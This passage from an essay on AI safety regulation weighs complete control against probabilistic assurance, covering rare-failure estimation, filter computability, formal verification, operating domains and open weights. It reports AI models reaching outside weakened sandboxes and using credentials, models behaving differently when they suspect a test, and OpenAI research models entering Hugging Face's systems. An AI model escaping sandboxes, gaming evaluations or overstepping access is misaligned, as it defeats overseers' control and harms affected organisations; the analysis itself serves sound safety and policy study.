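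They also found that the wording of a request can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender five times in a trillion. An ordinary rewording raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. The first figure is probably rough, but a developer that tested only the original wording would have been badly misled. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

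*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's answers. It keeps the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If every stage kept the worst tenth, four stages would reach the worst one in 10,000. The method produced estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues ran it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those last two models they measured excessively long answers, and the prompts came from a mathematical recipe rather than from users. They say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

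### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues instead use extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to extrapolate from a set of test queries to a much larger one. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in the larger set. To do this, they convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). Near the extreme, these scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line and extend it.

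Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10^6 chance of success and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10^5 chance. The exponent falls by a sixth, from 6 to 5. On a straight line, it falls by a sixth of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 4.2 at 10,000 and 3.5 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore succeed about once in 3,000 tries.

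To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20.

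Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence as a low-compute proxy for all harmful answers. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They list uncertainty estimates as future work, whereas probabilistic assurance requires a stated level of confidence. With errors this large, a regulator would probably accept a forecast only if it were far below the risk threshold, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more.

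### Training the probability down

Developers can also try to make failures rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, but it directly penalises a bad output only when the model produces one during training. As bad outputs become rarer, the training gets fewer chances to suppress them.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find bad outputs the main model might still produce, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. In a toy experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. With standard training, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept reducing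 it, to a much lower level, with almost no loss in average quality.

On larger models, of 135 million and one billion parameters (still tiny by frontier standards), RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average quality and bad outputs, and it seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to work less well on a model that already produces few bad outputs, because the second model would have few examples to learn from. The second model is trained to be harmful, so a developer would have to protect it from theft.

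Cutting p tenfold lets people use the model ten times as often at the same total risk, which is valuable under probabilistic assurance but may not be enough under a complete-control standard. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities never gives zero, so training can make an output rarer without ruling it out. Ruling it out requires something outside the model, such as a decoder that discards unlikely tokens or a program that blocks the output.

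### Why a 3.1% test rate is not a deployment rate

Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but without some of Fable's safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

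The testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so it would be a mistake to put 3.1% into the repeated-use formula and conclude that the model has a 96% chance of doing this at least once in 100 tasks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind, in which the model gets a routine task, a flawed sandbox and something useful just outside it. The test had more than 1,700 scenarios and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

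The 3.1% is the probability of a failure given that the sandbox has a hole and the model has a reason to use it. The failure rate in deployment also depends on how often real tasks combine the two. If, hypothetically, one task in 100,000 did, and the model behaved as it had in the test, it would fail in about one in three million tasks. A developer would have to measure the actual frequency. Ordinary instructions can also change the failure rate. 杨 reports that telling models about the sandbox and its limits cut the share of scenarios in which they reached outside it by 68% to 96%.

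The true failure rate could also be higher than the test suggests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, in separate behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice.

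The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Siren test, the newest models reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without reasonable authority in only 0.6% to 1.6%. A complete-control standard would probably count all of these as breaches, while a probabilistic standard would first require an estimate of how often each kind leads to harm.

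### Does randomness make control incoherent?

The argument that randomness makes a demand for complete control senseless rests on two weak premises: that a model's outputs are random, and that nobody can control a random process.

Developers can remove the randomness, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. This makes models somewhat safer, because an attacker who is refused can no longer get an answer by repeating the same question 10,000 times. But Wu and Hilton, and Eshra and colleagues, always took the top token in their experiments and still had rare outputs to measure, because the inputs varied. Even without randomness, ignorance about new inputs remains an obstacle to complete control.

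The second premise is wrong about random processes in general. Nobody can predict when a particular uranium nucleus will split, yet operators hold a reactor's power steady. A large reactor has around 10^20 fissions per second, and random variation mostly averages out over so many events. The operators control the total, which is what matters for safety because no single fission can hurt anyone.

Some harms from AI work the same way. A company whose customer-service model wrongly denies 2% of refunds can measure that rate, lower it and set aside money for the mistakes. Averaging doesn't help when one output could do enormous damage, such as a working recipe for a pandemic virus. For such harms, the reactor analogy supports control only if something else can prevent the output from causing damage.

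Randomness makes compliance with a complete-control standard partly a matter of luck. Suppose two developers each have a model that is used a million times, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure on each use. Each developer has a 37% chance of a clean record, so one could face a penalty while the other, with an equally safe model, faces none. This is an objection about fairness, but lawmakers accept similar luck elsewhere. For example, a careless driver who hits someone usually gets a heavier sentence than one who doesn't.

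Randomness alone therefore prevents a developer from promising that a freely sampled model will never produce a particular bad output, however often people use it, if nothing outside the model blocks that output. The developer can still promise a low failure rate, a working off switch or a block on outputs that ordinary software can recognise exactly.

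## Which prohibitions can be enforced without exception

A developer can promise to block outputs that ordinary software recognises exactly, so what a complete-control standard can cover depends on which outputs those are. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, settles this for some rules. It also shows that never missing a forbidden output can mean blocking permitted ones, as a filter that blocks everything does.

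### When a perfect filter exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a prohibition as a set of forbidden texts. A filter is a program that reads each prompt and output, then blocks the output or lets it through. The paper calls a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

The central result concerns a model that could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. For such a model, an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable. A set is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly reports whether any given text belongs to the set.

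If a program can decide whether any given text is forbidden, the developer can use it as the filter. Conversely, anyone with an exact filter can use it to decide whether a given text is forbidden. They run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces the text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. They then give the filter that prompt and text, and its output shows whether the text is forbidden. An undecidable set of forbidden texts therefore cannot have an exact filter.

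For an undecidable set, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections, but no exact filter exists for an undecidable set. When the filter is sound, all its mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks. Neither better engineering nor using a second language model as the filter can remove this limit.

### A rule about effects and a rule about actions

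Suppose a law forbids a model to write any program that would delete a user's files. A filter enforcing this law has to determine from a program's text whether running it would ever delete a user's files.

For any program M, a programmer can write a longer one that first runs M, with no visible effect, and deletes the files if M finishes. The longer program breaks the law if and only if M finishes. If M searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops when it finds one, the filter would have to settle the conjecture to classify the longer program correctly. A perfect filter would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. If a checker could, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite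 of what the checker predicts.

Running the suspect program in isolation helps only partly. If the program deletes something, the tester knows it is harmful, but if it has deleted nothing after a week, it might still delete something in the second week.

A rule against deleting files can be enforced if it applies to the action rather than to the program. The program runs, and a monitor between it and the disk blocks every command to delete a file. The monitor stops every deletion without having to predict anything, and it doesn't interfere with programs that delete nothing. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact as long as the rule specifies the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one.

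Those conditions can fail in practice. In the Anthropic incidents described earlier, the boundary was not where the testers thought it was. A monitor also loses its advantage when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. For example, if a rule forbids a program from writing files with dangerous contents, the monitor is back to judging text.

| Rule | Can software enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
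| Never output a phrase on this list | Yes, by comparing text |
| Never output a false statement of arithmetic | No; Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program can sort all true statements from false ones |
| Never output a program that would delete files | No, because of the halting problem |
| Never output a program that deletes files in its first million steps | Yes, by running it for a million steps in isolation |
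| Never let a running program delete files | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it |

Restricted versions of rules about meaning can work, although the table might suggest that such rules always fail. For example, a program can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic that uses addition but not multiplication.

### How far the theorem reaches

Every commercial model has a limit on the length of its answers, so it can produce only a finite number of texts. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that an exact filter therefore exists in principle, if only as a list of verdicts on every possible output. That list would be too long to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. For an undecidable rule, there is also no general method for constructing the filter from the length limit, though a particular filter might still be easy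 to build.

The theorem also doesn't cover the ban on helping someone poison a water supply. Amer and colleagues prove a result about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but their recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". The poisoning ban has a more basic problem, because nobody has defined the set of forbidden answers, so a program cannot match it. Two chemists could disagree, for example, about whether a paragraph on chlorine gives real help.

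The result rules out a general promise of perfect filtering, but it has little bearing on how well any given filter works. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect set a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker, which is close to probabilistic assurance.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

The file-deletion argument is one case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem says that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It applies only to behaviour, so questions about how a program is written, such as whether its code contains a certain word, can be easy to answer. Rice judged programs by the results they return, but a program can do damage without ever returning a result, so Amer and colleagues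 restate the theorem for actions.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a containment program that must stop a superintelligence whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. That program would have to tell whether running any given program on any given input will cause harm. But anyone could add a harmful instruction to the end of an arbitrary program, and the result would do harm exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

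The conclusion depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their container must never stop a harmless run, so it is exact in the sense above. The proof doesn't cover a container that also stops harmless runs, the crudest example being a computer that nobody switches on. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, they changed "such containment" to "total containment".

### Proof for a system built to allow it

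*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns procedures that must work on every program, and it leaves open what can be proved about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves mention about 40 tiny programs that mathematicians believed, but had not proved, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them, although the general problem remains undecidable.

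A developer can also choose which program to build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some stated requirement. But they show that engineers could build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved safe. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This would block the file-deletion argument, which works only if M might run forever.

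A regulator could enforce, without exception, a rule that no model may run unless a checking program accepts a proof of its safety. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the rule is decidable even though safety in general is not. However, the regulator would have to turn away every safe model whose developer has no proof. Alfonseca and colleagues think this sacrifices too much, because provable programs are too restricted to help with epidemics or poverty. Their theorem does not establish this judgement about usefulness.

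*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a tradeoff between safety, trust and capability under strict definitions. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is safe. For any system that is both, there are problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. The result covers tasks such as planning and checking programs. It does not establish how often such problems would come up in ordinary work.

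### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making proof the normal basis for AI safety. Powerful AI would consist of code that carries a proof of its own compliance, running on chips that run only such code. A proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. One widely used proof checker is about 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, provided they wrote the checker and understood the requirement the code had to meet. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a useful method, and other tools would rewrite it as ordinary code.

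*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect the world. It must cover every effect that matters for safety and include its own uncertainty. The specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about risk. The verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

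An invented example is an AI that controls the chlorine in a town's water. The world model would describe how chlorine mixes and decays, how quickly the pumps respond and how wrong the sensors can be. The specification would set the permitted range of chlorine levels. The verifier would have to show that the controller keeps the chlorine within that range for every sensor reading and level of demand in the model. Engineers already write specifications like this for drones and medical devices.

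The certificate can be an upper limit on the probability of failure, despite the word "guaranteed". Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and count only levels 8 and above as strong. Level 9 includes proofs that failure is impossible within the model and proofs that its probability is below some figure. So most of the programme would serve probabilistic assurance at least as well as complete control.

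Even a proof that a system never fails in a world model gives only a probability that it never fails in the real world. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A property proved for n steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This has the same form as the formula for repeated use, so the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs.

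### What critics say nobody can specify

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the hardest case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the reader and the world that the model would have to include, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure could stand in for harm, but a capable system might satisfy it and still do damage. Enforcing a rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

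One proposal handles human behaviour by listing a range of possible actions and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This is reasonable for a self-driving car, because pedestrians' speed is limited. For a chatbot, the range would have to include a reader trying to poison a reservoir. Almost any useful answer about toxic chemicals would then fail, so a sound verifier would block most of what a water engineer needs.

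Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and never to the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is far harder. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

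In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the three components only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Inspectors can examine written assumptions more easily than unwritten ones, but those assumptions may still be false.

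A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the biology example attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, which was for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a list of sequences but no simulated human. A machine can check a sequence against a list, but a rule against all harmful DNA is about effects, which is the same boundary that Amer and colleagues found. The list would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had added to it.

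Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI have less to offer on psychology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. A commenter on the post's Alignment Forum version asks how anyone could write a specification that forbids an AI to exploit human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks they could formally verify. If that share is small, a proof requirement would probably amount to a ban rather than a safety rule.

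### What engineers have verified by 2026

The best examples of verified systems are small pieces of conventional software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann describes a US defence research programme that put verified components, including seL4, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by hired testers. Ammann adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size. Attackers have also broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

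Ammann directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that set out in 2024 to build support for releasing powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that international agreement on this now looks less likely, so the programme has turned to other ways of protecting society, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building verification tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that the programme expected them to gain many of the skills it needed anyway. The programme's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

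A firewall suits this approach because its designers can state exactly what it must do. Faster AI provers should make such proofs easier and let engineers verify larger programs, but they help much less when nobody knows how to write the specification. Ammann expects that as proof becomes easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

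### Where an exact rule is possible

Of the four things a developer might have to control, the means of stopping a model is the best candidate for a rule without exceptions, because shutdown is an action that engineers can build hardware to carry out. Tegmark and Omohundro describe chips that run only while they receive a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so a regulator could stop a system by withholding the tokens. The rule would cover only chips with that design, and those chips would have to resist tampering.

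To control users, a developer can set an exact rule about credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, although existing software often fails to meet that standard. But a thief with the owner's password also satisfies the rule, and no check of credentials reveals what a user intends.

An exact rule on outputs can cover listed phrases, listed sequences and named actions that pass through a monitor. It can cover every output with a harmful meaning or effect only if lawmakers accept a filter that also blocks harmless ones. A duty to know everything a model can do is even harder to enforce, because Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine this from a program's code. An exact rule on abilities can therefore only require developers to run named tests.

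Lawmakers who accept overblocking cannot estimate its extent from the theorem. A sound filter for an undecidable rule blocks infinitely many permitted texts, but they may all be texts that nobody would ever want. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some sound filter blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes a finite list of common, harmless outputs and blocks everything else. That could work for a bank's customer-service model with a few hundred standard replies. But an open-ended assistant writes new text in nearly every answer, so a useful list would be impossibly long, and a filter with a short list would block almost everything.

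Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more answers is not always safer, because a filter can withhold a warning or a remedy. A filter that refuses every question about poisons in drinking water also refuses the engineer who wants to know which ones to test for. A complete-control duty that counts only forbidden answers would give the developer no reason to care about that refusal.

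## Open-ended use, modification and released weights

A bank can list the replies its customer-service model needs because it knows roughly what customers will ask. Older industries also depend on knowing how a system will be used. Inspectors approve a lift for a maximum load, and regulators approve an autopilot for a particular aircraft and particular phases of flight. These approved conditions are the system's operating domain. A general-purpose language model has no such limits, because it accepts any text and, as an agent, can use any tool that someone connects to it.

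### Approval for listed conditions

The idea is best known from self-driving cars, whose domain may specify the type of road, the weather, the region and the time of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation even within such limits, so testers try to cover the essential scenarios. Outside the limits, the test results no longer apply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes this a formal rule for AI agents: an agent that leaves its certified domain loses every guarantee that depends on that domain. The domain can also exclude actions that a system is able but not permitted to take, such as a robot crossing a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it.

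*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes operating domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined operating domain, because the model has too many applications. Aviation regulators certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have never tried to certify a generic vehicle. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, so a model used as both a homework helper and a hospital assistant would need two.

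Someone still has to specify the domain, and experts usually do this by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says this becomes harder as the real-world setting gets more complex, and proposes deriving the domain from data instead. That may work for a machine with a fixed task, but records of past use cannot describe a use that nobody has tried yet.

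A model can also change after its assessment. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, list several ways, including new tools, better prompts and fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. For example, asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. They consider it nearly impossible to test for every task a model might do well, and they note that the harm in an output may depend on facts the developer cannot see. Whether an edited photograph of a person is art or disinformation may depend on whether that person agreed to it.

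### What a test set leaves out

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical regulator checking that a chatbot inside a children's toy refuses dangerous requests. The regulator uses an invented benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, with three dangerous requests and three safe ones. Only the dangerous ones, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", contain the word "help". A model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing whenever it saw "help", but it would still answer a child who asked for bomb instructions without using that word. Refusing every mention of "bomb" would also produce a perfect score, but the model would then refuse many questions about the Second World War.

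A longer test would catch both shortcuts, but its authors would still have to think of the inputs. Even a test that includes every kind of request measures the failure rate only for its own mixture of them. With two kinds of request, A and B, the overall failure rate is:

(share of A × failure rate on A) + (share of B × failure rate on B)

Suppose a model fails once in ten million ordinary requests and once in 1,000 requests about industrial chemicals. If one in 100,000 test requests is about industrial chemicals, the measured failure rate will be about one in nine million. Then a customer builds the model into a product for factories, where one request in ten is about industrial chemicals. The failure rate rises to about one in 10,000, roughly 900 times the measured rate, even though the model is the same.

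If the requests within each kind stay the same and no kind becomes more than r times as common as in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r. In the example, chemical requests became 10,000 times as common, so the test could have guaranteed only a failure rate below about one in 900. If the test left out a kind of request, there is no finite r for it, and the test sets no limit on how often the model fails on those requests.

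A developer that hosts its model could use this limit to define an operating domain. It would set a maximum share for each kind of request, compare its usage records with the test mixture, and redo the estimate when the two diverged. Rare conditions would need the most attention. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that most of the social cost of AI failures in real operations comes from combinations of rare conditions.

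### The argument against regulatory benchmarks

Stanovsky and colleagues go further and argue that benchmarks cannot provide the assurance regulators expect. In their view, tests work for cars and medicines because a causal theory connects the test to later use. For example, force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. No such theory connects a language model's answer to one question with its answer to the next. They add that formal verification cannot provide that assurance at this scale either. Even checking that a model will begin every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

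They also answer the objection that cars and drugs carry uncertainty too. When a drug does harm, they argue, scientists can correct the theory behind it, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. They respond to the suggestion that a benchmark could consist of typical user requests by arguing that developers revise a model until it passes, so a good score may show only that the model fits the test.

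The argument is too strong if it means that testing provides no assurance. The rule of three works without a causal theory, provided that the trials are independent, represent the use in question, and come from a test to which the developer has not fitted the model. Regulators have approved medicines on trial evidence before anyone understood how the medicines worked. Extending results from tested conditions to untested ones does require a causal theory, so the argument is much stronger against an open-ended assistant than against a narrow product whose use stays stable.

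Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of regulation based on use. For high-risk uses, such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the model's decisions and take responsibility for them, however well the model scored. For low-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, the product would carry a warning label like those on cigarettes, and users would decide whether to accept the risk. They acknowledge that a human overseer can become a "rubber stamp".

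Neither tier requires an estimate of how often the model fails, which is an advantage if nobody can make a good one. But a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to one tier, because a person can use it for a word game and then ask it for help poisoning a town's water supply. The label would warn that user but wouldn't protect the people who drink the water.

### Who can stop the model at each stage

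The developer's control weakens as a model moves away from its own servers.

| Stage | Who decides how people use it | What the developer can stop | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | The developer sets rules; users choose requests | Any account, any request its filters catch, or the whole service | Yes |
| Customer's application running on the hosted model | The customer, who chooses the tools and the users | The customer's access | Yes, but not actions the application has already taken |
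| Fine-tuned copy on the developer's servers | The customer, who also chooses the training data | The customer's access and the copy itself | Yes |
| Stolen copy | The thief | Nothing directly; it can call the police | No |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads them | New downloads from its own site | No |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the power to alter or withdraw the released copies, but it also counts the fact that the model cannot be recalled as a benefit to users. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines, for example, keeps its data private, and the provider cannot change or withdraw the model.

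People can obtain a model's weights without its developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. They add that thieves can take a model before its developer has deployed it.

Developers that plan to release weights have to act before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing the weights. This reduction may last longer than refusal training, which AISI says people with the weights can often undo easily. Later fine-tuning might still restore some of the ability.

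### Control before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of this about a week later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. A duty that began at release would not have covered that model. California's AB 1 would close this gap by requiring an assessment before internal use.

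The delay also exposes a weakness in shutdown rules. OpenAI had the models on its own systems and quarantined the main model's weights once it knew what had happened. If an inspector had ordered a shutdown a few days earlier, it might well have worked, but OpenAI did not yet know that it had a reason to order one. Developers that must be able to shut a model down therefore also need a duty to notice when to do it. This second duty is much harder to write without exceptions, because monitors have to judge what an agent is doing and will sometimes get it wrong.

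The models were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure what they could do. Probabilistic assurance depends on such tests, so a risk estimate that covered only public use would leave out the danger of running them.

### Assurance or open access

In *Politicians can't change math*, Howard (2024), of the AI research company Answer.AI, defended open models and argued that nobody can give assurance that a released model won't cause harm, because anyone with the weights can change them. Howard wrote that changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights can transform a model's behaviour. Howard was criticising California's SB 1047, and read the bill as making developers vouch for a model even after other people had changed up to a quarter of its weights. Under such a rule, a microwave maker would have to promise that no modified oven would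 ever hurt anyone. Howard concluded that lawmakers could have assurance against harm or let people outside the big technology companies have access to models, but not both. Howard favoured access, and suggested regulating harmful uses or holding developers responsible only for unmodified models.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejects the claim that the bill required a guarantee. The draft that required "reasonable assurance" specified that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings accepts that the final bill could make open release harder, since a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It says a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

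Howard is right that no developer can safely release weights under a complete-control standard if one harmful answer from any altered copy counts as a breach. But people's ability to modify released weights proves less about risk. Anyone with enough money can also train a dangerous model from scratch, so a release matters because it makes the dangerous version cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that creating the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost vastly less.

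A developer can study that saving before release. It can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for the harmful task and see how much the result would help a criminal who already has a library and a search engine. If it would help very little, the developer might meet a risk threshold and release the weights too. But the estimate would have to allow for years of better tools and fine-tuning. Buhl and colleagues' safety case lets a developer prepare a new assessment when a model exceeds its margin, but a new assessment is of little use when nobody can withdraw the model.

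Open models can also reduce risk by helping defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A full risk estimate would have to count both the risk that open models add and the risk they reduce, and the balance may differ between hacking and poisoning.

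### How long a closed model stays ahead

Open models now trail closed ones by so little that controlling a closed model limits access to its abilities only temporarily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index on 3 December 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

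Other measures show longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can fit their models to questions they have seen.

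A complete-control duty that covered only closed models would therefore probably delay public access to a given ability by less than a year. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. To make the control last, lawmakers would also have to restrict open releases, including those from foreign companies.

### Narrowing the domain

A developer could instead give a hosted model an operating domain by limiting it to one subject. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) shows how to put a provable limit on the chance of a given off-topic answer. The method pairs a capable model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The capable model drafts an answer, and the system returns it only if the probability the capable model gives it is no more than a set multiple of the guide's. Otherwise the system tries again, up to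 T times, and then declines. The guide doesn't receive the user's prompt, so no jailbreak can change the probability it gives an answer.

For every possible prompt, the chance of a particular answer N tokens long is at most:

T × c^N × the answer's probability under the guide

Here c is the highest ratio that the system allows per token. In an invented example, a health chatbot could give a 20-token answer about tax fraud. With c = 100, T = 10 and a guide probability of one in 10,000 for each token, the limit is 10 × 10^40 × 10^−80, or 10^−39.

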